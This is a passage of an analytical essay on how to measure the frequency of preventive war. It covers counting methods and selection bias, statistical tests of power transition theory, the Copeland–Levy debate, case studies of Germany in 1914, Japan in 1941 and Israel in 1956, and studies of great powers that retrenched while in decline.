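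All these counts of wars leave out preventive strikes, such as Israel's 1981 raid on the Iraqi reactor, which killed far too few people to reach the usual threshold of 1,000 battle deaths. Schildkraut's *Where There Are Good Arms There Must Be Good Laws* instead examines militarized disputes, which include mere threats. The standard database has about 2,300 of them. Lebow's *Why Nations Still Fight* (2025) rejects death thresholds and studies 88 wars and interventions since 1945. Lebow sorts them into fifteen types, such as border disputes and regional rivalries. He doesn't include preventive war as a type and analyzes motives separately, much as Levy would want.

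### Out of how many?

Even if everyone agreed on a list of preventive wars, it would not show whether such wars are rare. Lindley notes that his percentages compare preventive wars only with other wars. He found between 15 and 23 in about 180 years and declines to say whether that is frequent.

To measure how aggressive different kinds of states are, Lebow added up the years that states spent as dominant, great, rising or declining powers, for a total of 2,647. His 19 security cases are a fifth of the wars he studied, but there was only roughly one for every 140 of those years.

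An invented example shows how much the rates can differ. Over fifty years, the ten states in a region fight 20 wars, and historians agree that four were preventive. In the same period there are 40 power shifts large enough to worry the declining side. The archives record eight times when leaders seriously considered a preventive attack, including the four that led to war.

| Four preventive wars compared with | Number | Rate |
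|---|---|---|
| All wars | 20 | 20% |
| Dyad-years (45 pairs of states, each observed for 50 years) | 2,250 | 0.18% |
| Large power shifts | 40 | 10% |
| Recorded decisions | 8 | 50% |

The share of wars that are preventive is the right measure for explaining why wars happen. It doesn't help predict whether a declining state that is still at peace will start one, and it can rise simply because other kinds of war have become less common.

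Dyad-years, the usual unit in statistical studies of war, include years of peace, but also many pairs of states with nothing to fight about. If the researcher adds ten distant, peaceful states to the region, the number of dyad-years rises to 9,500 and the rate falls to 0.04 percent, although no government has behaved differently. Counting by pairs can also miss the threat that leaders had in mind. In 1914 German leaders feared two enemies fighting together, which no single pair of states captures.

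Counting power shifts comes closest to what a forecaster needs, since the question is what declining states do, but the shifts are hard to identify. Lebow and Benjamin Valentino ranked states by multiplying national income by population. On this measure Russia led Europe from the early 1700s until the United States passed it in 1895, though most contemporaries thought that France and then Britain led for much of that time. China passed the United States on the same measure in the 1980s, so a researcher who took the ranking literally would count a peaceful change of leadership that hardly anyone noticed.

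The opposite error is to miss shifts that frightened people. Levy notes that the standard power index, based on measures such as population, steel and military spending, does not adequately capture the completion of the Trans-Siberian railway, Egypt's purchase of Czech arms or Iraq's nuclear program. All three arguably gave a rival a motive to attack. A researcher using an index that misses such shifts may leave out the cases most likely to end in war, or record the wars without the shifts that led to them.

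Counting decisions brings the researcher closest to leaders' reasoning, but it is unclear what qualifies as one. If a cabinet discusses an attack every year for ten years and never launches it, the researcher could count one decision for peace or ten. A staff plan that no minister read does not count as a decision.

### Wars that did not happen

Counting decisions also requires finding the cases in which a government considered a preventive war and decided against it. These are harder to find than wars, which leave plenty of evidence and prompt historians to study their causes. A rejected proposal may leave only a line in the minutes, or no record at all if it was discussed in private. Some governments keep and release better records than others, so known cases of restraint will come disproportionately from more open governments. Recent cases will often be missing because the files are still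 closed.

Suppose the leaders in the invented region also rejected 12 proposals to attack that left no accessible record. The true rate would be four attacks in 20 decisions, or 20 percent, instead of 50 percent. Omitting these cases raises the estimate because proposals that lead to war are much more likely to leave a record.

Some cases in which a state considered an attack but did not launch one are documented well enough to study. Scott Silverstone has examined why British leaders rejected military action against Germany in 1936, when German troops entered the Rhineland. American officials debated strikes on North Korean nuclear facilities in 1994. But historians study such cases partly because an attack was a real possibility. They pay less attention to cases in which a state declined relative to a rival and nobody proposed a war, and a forecast of how often power shifts lead to war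 has to include those cases too.

Studies that begin with wars, as A. J. P. Taylor's did, leave out peaceful declines. In the invented region, fear of decline preceded all four preventive wars, but no preventive war followed 36 of the 40 large shifts.

A bias in the other direction can make the observed rate too low. If some states hold back from arming because they expect to be attacked, as Monteiro and Debs's model predicts, the shifts that researchers observe will tend to be those that the rising state thought it could survive. Suppose that ten states in the region gave up weapons programs for this reason, and that their rivals would have attacked. If all ten had gone ahead, there would have been 14 preventive wars in 50 shifts, or 28 percent, instead of four in 40, or 10 percent. Because the observed rate was measured after states had adjusted to the threat of attack, it would understate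 the risk to a rising state that ignored the danger.

Nobody knows how many rising states have limited their buildup because they feared a preventive attack. Levy observes that most case studies of preventive war concentrate on the state that might attack and neglect what its rising adversary perceived. Before 1914, German leaders feared that Britain would destroy their fleet in harbor, as it had attacked the Danish fleet at Copenhagen in 1807. Germany kept building ships anyway, so the naval race is well documented. A government that had the same fear and quietly built fewer ships would probably look to historians like one with modest ambitions.

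## Statistical studies of power shifts and war

For more than forty years, political scientists have used statistics to test whether pairs of states whose relative power was changing fought more often than pairs whose relative power was stable. Most of the early studies tested a theory in which the rising state starts the war, so their results are only indirect evidence about preventive war.

### The rising state as attacker

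The best-known early test of power transition theory is Organski and Kugler (1981). *The War Ledger* compares the theory with the older idea of a balance of power, which predicts peace when great powers are about equally strong, war when one pulls ahead, and an attack by the stronger side. Power transition theory predicts war when the powers are about equal, peace when one is well ahead, and an attack by the weaker side. In this account, the dominant state and its supporters have divided up the benefits of the international order before other countries become powerful. A country that rises later gets only a small share, and it may fight for a larger one as it nears equality with the leader.

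They measured power by gross national product and followed pairs of the strongest states, which they treated as contenders for dominance, over periods of about twenty years. In ten of their observations neither state overtook the other, and none of these ended in a major war. In another ten, one state overtook the other, and five of these ended in war. They found no such pattern among weaker states.

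If five wars fell at random on these twenty observations, all five would land among the overtakings about 1.6 percent of the time. But a study of pairs can count the same world war more than once, because it involves several pairs of great powers. With three separate wars instead of five, the chance rises to about 10 percent. Even if all five are counted separately, half of the overtakings in the table passed without a major war.

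The larger problem is that a link between parity and war doesn't show who wanted the war or why. In Organski and Kugler's theory, the challenger starts the war, not the declining state, and the challenger is usually still the weaker side. Organski wrote in an earlier book, quoted by Monteiro and Debs, that the weaker side started almost all the major wars of the twentieth century. If so, many of the wars that support power transition theory are evidence against the idea that dominant states attack their challengers.

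But a weaker state is not necessarily a rising one. Japan was weaker than the United States in 1941 and falling further behind. In 1914 Germany was a rising challenger to Britain but expected to decline relative to Russia. A dataset of pairs of states could therefore count the First World War as a challenger's war in the row for Germany and Britain and as a preventive war in the row for Germany and Russia, with no indication of which rivalry mattered more to German leaders.

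### Why would a rising state attack?

Lee (2006), in *When Are Power Shifts Dangerous?*, objects that a rising state has little reason to start a war when it could wait and then fight or bargain from a stronger position. Kim and Morrow make the related criticism that a state should press for better terms as soon as it expects to get them, and its rivals should grant them as it grows stronger, so grievances should not build up until they cause a major war.

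Power transition theorists argue that parity provides the opportunity for war and dissatisfaction with the existing order the motive. Douglas Lemke and Suzanne Werner tested this combination in *Power Parity, Commitment to Change, and War* (1996), using South American states as well as great powers. They treated an unusually large military buildup by the challenger as a sign that it was determined to change the status quo, and found war more likely when such a buildup coincided with parity.

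This helps explain why Britain could tolerate being overtaken by a fairly satisfied United States. But the measure doesn't separate the two theories, because a challenger that is arming quickly may be preparing to attack and also gives its rival a reason to attack first. Lemke and Werner's result is what one would expect whether dissatisfied challengers start the wars or declining states start them before the challenger's buildup is complete.

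### Changing the measure of power

In *Power Transitions as a Cause of War*, Houweling and Siccama (1988) raised serious objections to Organski and Kugler's test procedure and ran their own test. They concluded that transitions were a strong predictor of war among all the major powers, not only the few contenders for dominance. But they changed the method, the measure of power and the list of major powers all at once, so it was unclear what produced the stronger result.

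In *Testing Power-Transition Theory Using Alternative Measures of National Capabilities*, de Soysa, Oneal and Park (1997) repeated the analysis with two measures of national power and varied the list of major powers. One measure was gross domestic product. The other was the Composite Index of National Capability (CINC), the standard power index in this field, which averages a state's shares of the world's population, urban population, iron and steel production, energy use, soldiers and military spending. They still found substantial support for the theory, but the strength of that support depended on the measure and on which states they included. A forecaster therefore can't take a single risk figure from these studies and apply it to a new case.

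CINC has another problem that matters a lot for studies of overtaking. Kadera and Sorokin (2004) showed mathematically in *Measuring national power* that it can misstate the balance between two states when other states enter or leave the comparison group. Suppose a simplified index has only two components, steel and soldiers, and a new state joins the group that makes as much steel as all the existing members combined but has no army. Nothing about states A and B has changed.

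| | Share of steel | Share of soldiers | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A before the new state joins | 60% | 20% | 40% |
| B before the new state joins | 30% | 45% | 37.5% |
| A after | 30% | 20% | 25% |
| B after | 15% | 45% | 30% |

B appears to have overtaken A because the newcomer halved both states' shares of steel, and A relied more on steel. Kadera and Sorokin found that errors of this kind create artificial transitions, hide real ones, change their timing and produce false relationships with conflict. They recommend multiplying the shares and taking a root (a geometric mean) instead of adding them. In this example, A then has 94 percent of B's power both before and after the newcomer enters. The geometric mean removes the distortion caused by a change in membership, but researchers must still decide whether steel and soldiers are the right things to measure.

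Researchers can also redate the shifts. Charles Doran's power cycle theory associates major war with "critical points", when the trend in a state's relative power changes course. *Power Transitions and Critical Points as Predictors of Great Power War* (Houweling and Siccama, 1991) showed that Doran's later changes to several dates had strengthened the association his theory predicted. Doran may have had good reasons for each change. But there have been few great-power wars, so moving a handful of dates can change the result substantially, and it is safer to set the dates before looking at the wars.

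Koch (2021) tested power transition theory using relative military power, which is closer than total economic output to what military planners compare. However, a test of parity still doesn't distinguish an attack by a challenger from one by a declining state.

### Allison's sixteen rivalries

The figure best known outside academia comes from Graham Allison's *Destined for War* (2017). Allison identified 16 cases in the past 500 years in which a rising power threatened to displace a ruling one, and counted 12 that ended in war. The four peaceful cases are Spain's rise past Portugal in the late fifteenth century, the American rise past Britain, the Soviet challenge to the United States, and Germany's growing influence in Europe since the 1990s.

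He calls the danger the "Thucydides Trap", after the ancient historian's claim that the growth of Athens and Sparta's fear of it made war inevitable. The challenger started at least two of the 12 wars, Germany's war in 1939 and Japan's attack on the United States in 1941. These don't fit the phrase, which suggests preventive war by a frightened ruling power.

Critics, including the political scientist Steve Chan, have objected to how Allison chose the cases. Allison used historical judgment to decide which rivalries qualified, rather than drawing them from a list of all power shifts above some measured size. Lee points out that the list omits Russia's peaceful response to its economic decline relative to Germany in the 1870s and 1880s. Adding twelve such peaceful shifts would lower the rate of war from 75 percent to 43 percent. But the list also oddly includes Germany after 1990 as a potential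 war with Britain and France, its NATO allies, and leaving that case out raises the rate to 80 percent.

Even if the list were a fair random sample, 16 cases would be compatible with a true rate between roughly 48 and 93 percent. The cases also aren't independent, since Germany is the challenger in several of them and the two world wars account for three.

The 75 percent also refers to whole rivalries, some of which lasted for generations. If a typical rivalry lasted fifty years and the risk were the same every year, a 75 percent chance of war over its course would mean a risk of about 2.7 percent a year. The 75 percent is therefore not an estimate of the chance that a current rivalry will soon end in war.

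### Testing the preventive motive directly

Lemke (2003), in *Investigating the Preventive Motive for War*, noted that there had been no general statistical study of how common the preventive motive was or whether it led to war. Using a measurable definition of the motive, he found that it was frequently present when wars were fought but had no consistent statistical effect on the probability of war.

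This is perhaps the strongest quantitative evidence against treating expected decline as a good predictor of war.

But a poor measure of the motive could produce the same result even if the motive mattered a great deal. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 pairs of states face an alarming power shift, and that their risk of war is 4 percent, against 1 percent for the rest. A researcher's index flags 100 pairs, but only 30 of them face such a shift. The flagged pairs then have a 1.9 percent risk of war and the others about 1.2 percent, which is a ratio of about one and a half instead of four. Only about two of the 13 expected wars would involve flagged pairs, so the study could easily miss the difference.

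Another possibility is that the motive leads to war only under certain conditions. *Preventive war and sovereign debt* extended Lemke's study of pairs of major powers from 1816 to 1992 and found evidence that higher interest rates made war more likely. An earlier paper on the same theory, *War with Sovereign Debt* by Krainin, Ramsay and Wang, illustrates how much borrowing could matter. In its example, two states divide the same amount of resources every year, and the rising state will have an even chance of winning a war once the shift is complete. The future gains the rising state could borrow against are worth about nine times one year's resources today.

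If Krainin and colleagues are right, Lemke's results could be inconsistent because his data mix periods when compensation was affordable with periods when it wasn't. But the finding on interest rates is weaker evidence than it may seem. Krainin and colleagues mention that American real interest rates jumped early in the Great Depression and again in 1937. The Depression also damaged trade and helped extremists into power, so high interest rates could have coincided with the approach of war in those years without doing much to cause it.

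### Estimating what leaders expected

The best quantitative support for the theory is Bell and Johnson's *Shifting Power, Commitment Problems, and Preventive War*, which models how much power states should have expected each other to have. A state was more likely to start a war when its rival's expected chances of winning improved.

The model estimates a state's prospects, which a measure of present parity cannot do. The test also identifies the attacker, so a war started by an impatient challenger does not count as evidence for the theory. Something else could still cause both the forecast shift in power and the attack. For example, two hostile states may be arming because they expect to fight. A model based on past capabilities would then forecast that one of them will grow stronger, and an attack by the other would look preventive even if the quarrel behind the arms race caused it.

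The model can also forecast only the kinds of power in its data. Levy thinks the standard index misses sudden steps in power, and recommends that statistical studies such as Lemke's use separate military, economic and demographic indicators and add measures of those steps. At least one kind of step, arms sales, is easy to measure.

Using separate indicators, rather than the same index for every state, would help because governments facing the same rival can fear different things. Levy notes that in the mid-1930s France worried most about the growth of the German army, while Britain worried most about the threat from the air. Japan in 1941 feared resource shortages and its inability to keep up with American economic power.

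Even when analysts agree on what to measure, their forecasts can differ widely. *Measuring and Forecasting the Rise of China* (Moyer, Meisel and Matthews, 2022) combined several dimensions of national power and projected them under 29 scenarios. China overtook the United States before 2060 in 26 of them, most often in the early 2040s. The paper also notes that some analysts think China has already overtaken the United States, while others think it is unlikely to do so this century. An American leader who accepted either of these views would see little reason for preventive war, because the transition would seem either already complete or unlikely to come this century. A single expected date would therefore hide much of what determines whether anyone has a motive for war.

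### A real effect on a rare event

The online course chapter *Commitment Problems* tests whether two states are more likely to have a militarized dispute, which may be no more than a threat, in a given year if their relative power changes by the next year. It uses data from 1816 to 2010, limited to neighboring states and pairs that include a major power. It finds a clear statistical relationship, but one too small to matter much in practice.

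The chapter takes the ratio of the two states' CINC scores in each year and measures the proportional change in that ratio on a scale from 0 to 1. If one state's score stays the same and the other's grows by 10 percent, the shift is 0.09. The average shift is 0.08 and the median is 0.05. Larger shifts go with a statistically significant increase in the probability of a dispute, but the chapter calls the practical difference "negligible".

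This may not be a close test of preventive war, because the measure doesn't distinguish the rising state from the declining one and uses the change that followed instead of the one leaders expected. A dispute can also cause the shift. Two states that threaten each other may call up soldiers and raise military spending, and troop numbers and spending both count toward the next year's scores.

The most serious limitation for testing the theory is that most of the shifts are small. In the two-period example, a state with a 0.8 chance of winning attacks only if it expects its chances to fall below 0.4. If its chance of winning equals its share of the two states' combined resources, as in the earlier growth calculation, that fall is a shift of about 0.83 on the chapter's scale, ten times the average annual change. A rival gaining at the average rate would need about 22 uninterrupted years to produce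 it. The comparison is therefore mostly between small shifts and slightly larger ones, and the bargaining model would predict peace in nearly all of these cases.

Experimenters can avoid this problem in a laboratory because they set the shift in power themselves and can make it as large as they like. Abbink, Dong and Huang (2022), in *Preventive Wars*, had people play a two-stage bargaining game in which a rising power made offers that a declining power could accept or reject by fighting. The rising power's chance of winning increased between the stages, and preventive wars were less common when the increase was smaller. This is good evidence that people can respond to the incentive when they know the size of the shift. It doesn't show how often governments face shifts that large, and losing money in a game is a poor substitute for the risks of a real war.

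Bell and Johnson's finding can also be true even if preventive wars are very rare. Suppose two rivals normally have a 1 in 1,000 chance of going to war in a given year. If an expected power shift doubles that chance, it rises to 2 in 1,000, or about 2 percent over ten years. If the shift makes war ten times as likely, the ten-year chance is 9.6 percent, which would worry any government, although peace would still be much more likely.

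The number of wars this effect adds depends on how many pairs of states face such a shift. If 5 percent of pairs face one in any year, and the shift doubles their risk of war, the extra wars make up slightly less than 5 percent of all wars. The effect would be real, but a historian reviewing all wars might hardly notice it. A forecaster who knew only that a state was declining would be right to expect peace.

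How much a power shift adds to the danger of war in a particular rivalry also depends on the starting risk. Doubling an annual risk of 5 percent adds 50 times as much danger as doubling a risk of 1 in 1,000. An estimate averaged over many pairs of states, most of which get along tolerably well, may therefore understate the danger between two hostile states that already expect to fight.

### Which declining states attack

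Lee examined twelve power shifts among the great powers from 1860 to 1945 to identify what made some of them dangerous. He argued that the outcome depended mainly on the declining state's military strategy. A state with an attrition strategy expects to wear the enemy down in a series of battles with heavy losses. A state with a maneuver strategy hopes to outflank or break through the enemy's front and paralyze its army by cutting its communications, as Germany did to France in 1940.

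A maneuver strategy makes war more attractive to a declining state because it could bring a quick victory with fairly low losses. The state also has more to lose by waiting, since further decline could ruin the plan's chances. And because the plan depends on surprise, the rising state is likely to underestimate its rival and offer too little in negotiations. An attrition strategy relies on material strength that both sides can see, which makes it easier for them to agree on terms.

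Lee reports that strategy correctly predicted war or peace in the large majority of the twelve cases. This suggests that decline alone predicts war poorly because states with similar losses of power can have very different prospects if they fight. Twelve cases are a small basis for a general rule, though, and causation may partly run the other way. A government that has decided on war has a reason to look for a plan that promises quick victory, while one that expects peace may never develop such a plan. Lee's explanation is also hard to use for forecasting, because a declining state will try to keep a plan secret if it depends on surprise.

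## Wars begun by states that feared decline

Lee used declining states' war plans to explain why some attack and others don't. The political scientist Dale Copeland thinks the distribution of power can explain much more, at least for the largest wars. In *The Origins of Major War*, he proposes dynamic differentials theory, which combines the great powers' current relative strength with their leaders' expectations of how it will change. He thinks earlier theories kept the two apart.

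### The dominant state in decline

Copeland assumes that states want security and can't be sure what their rivals will want in the future. Like Lee, he thinks a rising state is better off waiting, so the state most likely to start a major war is the one with the strongest military but a shrinking lead, even if its leaders are neither greedy nor reckless.

War becomes likely only when the decline looks both deep and inevitable. To judge this, Copeland distinguishes military power, economic power and potential power, meaning resources such as population and territory that a state could develop later. A state with the best army in its region but far fewer people than its neighbor may foresee a decline that military spending cannot reverse. A state whose army is merely out of date can modernize instead of fighting.

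Copeland argues that how strong a declining state must be to start a major war depends on the number of great powers. In a multipolar system, with three or more, it may have to fight several of them, so he expects a major war only if it has a marked military advantage. In a bipolar system, with two, it can attack when the two are roughly equal, and sometimes when it is weaker. He points out that Sparta and Athens, Carthage and Rome, and France and the Habsburgs were essentially equal when they went to war. As a multipolar example, he cites estimates that Germany's military strength in 1914 almost matched that of Britain, France and Russia combined.

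Leaders in Copeland's theory also consider the risk that a hard line will escalate into a war nobody planned. A declining state may accept that risk and provoke a crisis without attacking outright. Copeland uses this idea to extend his argument to the Cold War, including the Cuban missile crisis.

### What would count against the theory

Copeland examines the two world wars, seven earlier major wars from ancient Greece to Napoleon, and several Cold War crises. He finds that Germany started both world wars only after its leaders saw decline coming, and that a declining great power brought on each of the seven earlier wars. If he has read the cases correctly, they are strong evidence against theories in which rising states attack. But he examines only wars and dangerous crises, so his evidence, like A. J. P. Taylor's, can't show how often dominant powers in decline go to war.

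Three kinds of major war would be direct evidence against Copeland's theory: one started by a state that expected to keep rising, one started by a declining state in a multipolar system without being clearly superior, and one started by a declining state whose leaders thought the decline was temporary. A single peaceful decline would be weaker evidence, because Copeland claims only that decline makes war more likely. Many cases of dominant states that declined deeply and stayed at peace would be much stronger evidence.

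Such tests are hard to apply, however, because a researcher can choose among three kinds of power and several possible rivals, and can usually find some respect in which a state was declining. What leaders said and wrote at the time is therefore better evidence for or against the theory than any index of power.

### Germany in 1914

German commanders most feared 1917, when Russia was due to finish reforming its army and modernizing its railroads. They had voiced similar fears well before the crisis of July 1914. *The War Council*, from German History in Documents and Images, contains an account of the Kaiser's meeting with his military and naval chiefs in December 1912. Moltke, the chief of the general staff, wanted war soon, while Admiral Tirpitz wanted to delay it by a year and a half. Moltke answered that the navy would not be ready even then, and that the army's position would keep getting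 worse because Germany's finances were limited and its opponents could arm faster.

Jervis, Trachtenberg and colleagues (2017) debate in *New Light on 1914?* how far fear of decline drove the decision for war. Trachtenberg, whose essay opens the exchange, quotes Moltke as telling the foreign minister, Jagow, in 1914 that Germany was still more or less a match for its enemies, but that in two or three years he would not know how to deal with them. In the version given by the popular magazine Mental Floss, Moltke saw "no alternative to waging a preventive war".

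Bethmann Hollweg, Germany's chancellor in 1914, said in February 1918 that "in a certain sense it was a preventive war". He recalled the military's claim that Germany could still fight without being defeated in 1914 but not two years later. By then he had lost office and had an obvious interest in blaming the generals. His statements during the crisis are less clear. On 30 July 1914 he told the Prussian ministers that all the governments, including Russia's, were peaceable but had lost control of events.

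Bethmann had also insisted that the army let Russia mobilize first because, according to Levy, he worried about how Britain would react and believed that the Social Democrats would approve money only for a defensive war against Russia. Admiral Müller similarly favored an ultimatum to Russia or France that would "unleash the war with right on our side". But a government that still hoped for peace might also have waited for Russia to mobilize.

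By the end of July the preventive motive was also hard to separate from a preemptive one. In a memorandum reprinted as *The Army Intervenes in the Crisis*, Moltke (1914) pressed Bethmann to mobilize against Russia because he now thought a two-front war was inevitable. He warned that it would wreck the civilization of most of Europe for decades, and he did not expect the war to be short.

The German historian Fritz Fischer argued that Germany decided in early July 1914 to use the assassination of the Austrian heir at Sarajevo to start a continental war. Trachtenberg accepts that preventive reasoning influenced German policy but finds no proof that Germany made this decision. According to a diary, German leaders who met on 5 July thought Russia would stay out if Austria moved quickly against Serbia, and Jagow still hoped on 18 July that the conflict would remain local. On this reading, fear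 of Russia's strength by 1917 made German leaders more willing to risk a European war, but they did not set out to start one.

According to Robert Jervis's summary of the exchange, Copeland replies that the crucial evidence is how each government ranked the possible outcomes. He argues that Germany preferred a continental war to a local one against Serbia, whereas France and Russia preferred peace or a negotiated settlement and mobilized only when they thought war was days away. He gives the same answer to Trachtenberg's evidence that French officers were eager to fight. General Castelnau, the second most senior officer in the French army, wrote on 30 July that, strategically, there would never be a better occasion. Stephen Schuker, the third contributor, adds that such thinking in France and Russia was largely confined to soldiers, who had little power there.

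Copeland and Schuker are persuasive about France, since a general's enthusiasm is weak evidence of what his government wanted. Copeland's ranking of Germany's preferences is harder to reconcile with Jagow's hopes for a local war. Moltke's doubts are also a problem for Copeland's theory, which requires Germany to have had marked superiority. In May 1914 Moltke told his Austrian counterpart that Germany was not superior to the French, and analysts on his staff thought Germany could not destroy the French army as quickly as the war plan required. Later estimates may show that Germany had marked superiority, but Moltke, the general pressing hardest for war, was not at all sure of it.

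Schuker objects for a different reason. He argues that the war cannot reasonably be called preventive because Germany had no intelligence that Russia would turn hostile once it had rearmed. Fischer's definition of preventive war was similarly strict, requiring that the enemy actually intend to attack within a few years. Levy rejected that definition because he considers only what the attacker believes, so a war begun from an exaggerated fear of Russia would still count as preventive.

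Other explanations put the main cause inside Germany. Fischer and a group of German historians argued that the ruling classes hoped a successful war would ease social tensions at home. By the early 1990s few historians still accepted this account of German foreign policy. One piece of evidence against it is Bethmann's statement in June 1914 that a world war would greatly strengthen the Social Democrats and might topple some thrones.

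Niall Ferguson's domestic argument has held up better. Germany spent only 3.5 percent of its national income on the military just before the war. Ferguson thinks it could have afforded more, but its political institutions prevented it from raising the money. If he is right, Germany could have remedied the decline that frightened Moltke without going to war if its government had been able to spend more. The Strategy Bridge's *A Re-Examination of the Schlieffen Plan* lists pessimism about the future as one of several causes, alongside nationalism, militarism and the general staff's faith in attacking.

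Fear of Russia's strength by 1917 was probably necessary for Germany to back Austria at such a risk, though some serious historians, including Hew Strachan and Thomas Otte, deny that Bethmann was thinking of preventive war at all. It was certainly not sufficient. Moltke had much the same fear in December 1912, yet Bethmann was still holding Austria back in 1913. War also required the assassination and Austria's determination to act against Serbia. *Was the first world war a preventive war?* proposes that a war counts as preventive only if the preventive motive was the primary cause and other causes were absent or clearly subservient. That test is very hard to meet for 1914, because Austria had its own reasons to fight.

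### Japan in 1941

In the summer of 1941, after Japanese troops moved into southern Indochina, the United States froze Japan's assets and in effect cut off its oil. Japan produced very little oil, so its navy would use up its reserves while it waited, and American industry was pulling further ahead. Copeland, in a commentary published alongside Levy's 2011 essay, traces Japanese fears back to the Depression, when other countries restricted trade and Japan risked losing resources it badly needed. He describes Japan's attack on the United States as a desperate preventive war that its leaders considered the lesser of two evils and better fought now than later.

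In the two-period model of bargaining, a state as weak as Japan would never attack, because the rising state can concede everything at stake in the first period. But in 1941 the United States was toughening its terms and wanted Japan to leave China.

Suppose instead that the rising state will concede only an amount x today. The declining state then attacks if:

2pH − cA > x + pL + cB

Suppose the weak state has a 0.3 chance of winning a war today (pH) and a 0.05 chance tomorrow (pL), and each side loses 0.1 by fighting. War is worth 0.5 to the weak state and waiting is worth x + 0.15, where x is what it gets today, so it attacks if x is less than 0.35. If its chances stayed at 0.3, it would attack only if x were less than 0.1. When x is between 0.1 and 0.35, the state attacks only because it expects to decline, but a better deal today would still prevent the war. An embargo makes both problems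 worse because it lowers what the weak state has now and its chances of winning later.

This still doesn't explain why the United States would not offer better terms. Levy suggests it may have had a preventive motive too. Japan may have attacked partly to secure its regional superiority while it still could, and the United States may have put pressure on Japan partly to stop an expanding power from eroding its position in the world. Both could believe they were losing ground because Japan was looking at East Asia and the United States at the whole world. The concession Japan most needed, oil, would also have fueled the fleet that the United States wanted to contain, so the two were bargaining over future power as well as present interests.

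Levy also treats the attack as an example of leaders taking a large gamble because they saw only losses ahead. The model can explain the decision without assuming the leaders were unusually willing to take risks, since it predicts an attack when peace is bad enough. To tell the two explanations apart, historians would need to know how likely Japanese leaders thought they were to succeed.

Japan probably would not have attacked in December 1941 if its leaders had expected to be able to fight equally well two years later, because they could have waited to see how Germany's war against the Soviet Union turned out. But Japan had been far behind the United States in industry for years without attacking. Then Japan's own expansion provoked an embargo that cut its oil supply.

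The case fits Copeland's original theory badly because there were several great powers in 1941 and Japan was not superior to the United States, the one that mattered most. He instead explains the war by what Japan's leaders expected to happen to their trade. According to an Independent Institute review of one of his later books, he also applies trade expectations to other wars, including the American Revolutionary War, which he explains by colonial merchants' fears for their commerce. This broader theory explains Japan's case much better, but it also gives researchers another kind of decline to find once they know a war occurred.

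### Israel in 1956

Egypt's purchase of Czech arms in 1955 is one of Levy's non-nuclear examples of a step-level shift. Egypt's army needed time to absorb the new equipment, so Israel had a limited period in which it could still fight on favorable terms. A state can also offset a rival's arms purchase more easily than a rival's larger population, if another country is willing to sell it weapons.

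Levy hesitates to call the 1956 war preventive because fear of the arms was at most one of several necessary conditions. Bass (2015), in *A Surprise Out of Zion?*, nevertheless includes 1956 among four Israeli decisions to launch preemptive or preventive strikes, with those of 1967, 1981 and 2007. Bass notes that the attack surprised the Eisenhower administration. The United States had been a possible source of arms for Israel, but it could hardly offer help in return for restraint without knowing that war was close.

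The timing suggests that the arms sale was not enough to start a war. Israel attacked on 29 October 1956, about a year after the sale. British and French aircraft joined the offensive two days after it began, and their ground forces landed at the Suez Canal on 5 November (Golani 2010, *The Sinai War and Suez Crisis, 1956-7*). Their help improved Israel's chances and reduced its likely losses, which strengthens any motive for war, including one unrelated to decline.

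Quillette (2026) presents the 1956 war as one of three wars that Israel planned in order to rearrange the region, and treats the official grievance, Egypt's obstruction of Israeli shipping, as only part of the purpose. If so, Israel and its allies wanted more than to preserve the military balance. Israel's leaders blamed the war on eight years of Arab attacks. According to Tal (2009), in *Israel's Road to the 1956 War*, many scholars accepted this explanation and connected the border incidents since 1949 with the war. Years of violence could have made a war likely even without the Czech arms, or could have made the arms look more threatening.

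*The domestic sources of Israel's decision to launch the 1956 Sinai campaign* (2015) argues that domestic causes mattered as much as external ones. Mass immigration between 1948 and 1951 had caused a severe economic crisis. In this account, Prime Minister David Ben-Gurion, his party's bosses and the army, each with different interests, formed a coalition in favor of war between 1953 and 1956. If this coalition was already taking shape in 1953, some Israeli leaders wanted a war before Egypt bought the arms. The purchase could not have caused their wish for war, though it could still have persuaded doubters or determined the timing.

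Israel may also have helped bring about the shift in power. A speaker in The Jerusalem Fund's *Why Did the Drums of War Beat?* claims that Israel's attack on an Egyptian headquarters in Gaza in 1955 convinced Egypt's leader that he had to build up his army. The Jerusalem Fund is an advocacy group, and the claim needs better support than a talk. But a state under attack would plausibly look for weapons, and if the raid did lead Egypt to arm, Israel was partly responding to the consequences of its own attack.

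### How much the motive explains

Levy says he knows of no war for which the preventive motive was sufficient. That holds for these three cases, although they are among the most likely exceptions. In each, the motive was plausibly necessary, at least for the timing, but it was not enough without another factor: Austria's quarrel with Serbia, the oil embargo, or British and French support.

This does not refute Copeland, who claims only that certain states are the most likely to start major wars. He and Levy disagree more about how much relative strength and decline can explain by themselves. Copeland wants a theory that explains major war without relying on a particular country's ambitions or dissatisfaction. Levy treats fear of decline as a contributing cause whose strength also depends on leaders' attitudes to risk, the army's political influence and the government's security at home. He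 expects preventive and domestic motives to occur together quite often, because a failing economy can weaken both a state's army and its rulers.

Levy's view fits these decisions better. Copeland's theory can explain why German leaders would rather have fought in 1914 than in 1920, but it does much less to explain why they did not fight in 1912, when Moltke was already making the same case. It applies even less directly to the other two wars, since Israel was not a great power and Japan was not dominant. The advantage of Copeland's theory is that it identifies in advance which states to watch.

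Copeland and Levy may disagree less than they once did. According to the Independent Institute's review, Copeland now accepts that no one theory explains all events, and he distinguishes factors that propel states toward war from those that facilitate, constrain or accelerate it. British and French help in 1956 would be a facilitating factor, and the arms sale could be a propelling one. Levy could accept most of this, but he would probably still disagree about how often power is the propelling factor.

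Neither approach deals much with why these states were declining. Germany did not raise the money to keep up in the arms race, Japan's expansion led to the embargo, and Israel's raid may have encouraged Egypt to arm. If other policies could have slowed or avoided the decline, these governments were partly responsible for having to choose between war now and weakness later.

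## Declining great powers that accommodated or retrenched

Germany, Japan and Israel went to war when their leaders feared decline, but other states in that position did not. *Graceful Decline?* (MacDonald and Parent, 2011) compares 18 cases of great powers in decline since 1870 and concludes that such states often retrench, cutting their commitments and costs, and that this often works.

### Eighteen cases, then sixteen

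In their 2011 article, MacDonald and Parent counted a great power as in "acute relative decline" when it lost a place in the ranking by share of world output and the change lasted at least five years. According to *Resurrecting Retrenchment*, their Belfer Center summary for policymakers, the declining power retrenched in 11 to 15 of the 18 cases (61 to 83 percent), and war broke out around the time of the change in rank in one to four (6 to 22 percent).

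Declining powers were also 26 percent less likely than the average great power to start a dispute with another state. Over five years they reduced their military personnel by 0.8 percent on average, while other great powers added 2.1 percent. Their military spending rose by 2.2 percent, compared with 8.4 percent for the others. The summary that reports these figures nevertheless describes declining powers as cutting military budgets, so retrenchment in this sense can mean arming more slowly than other great powers.

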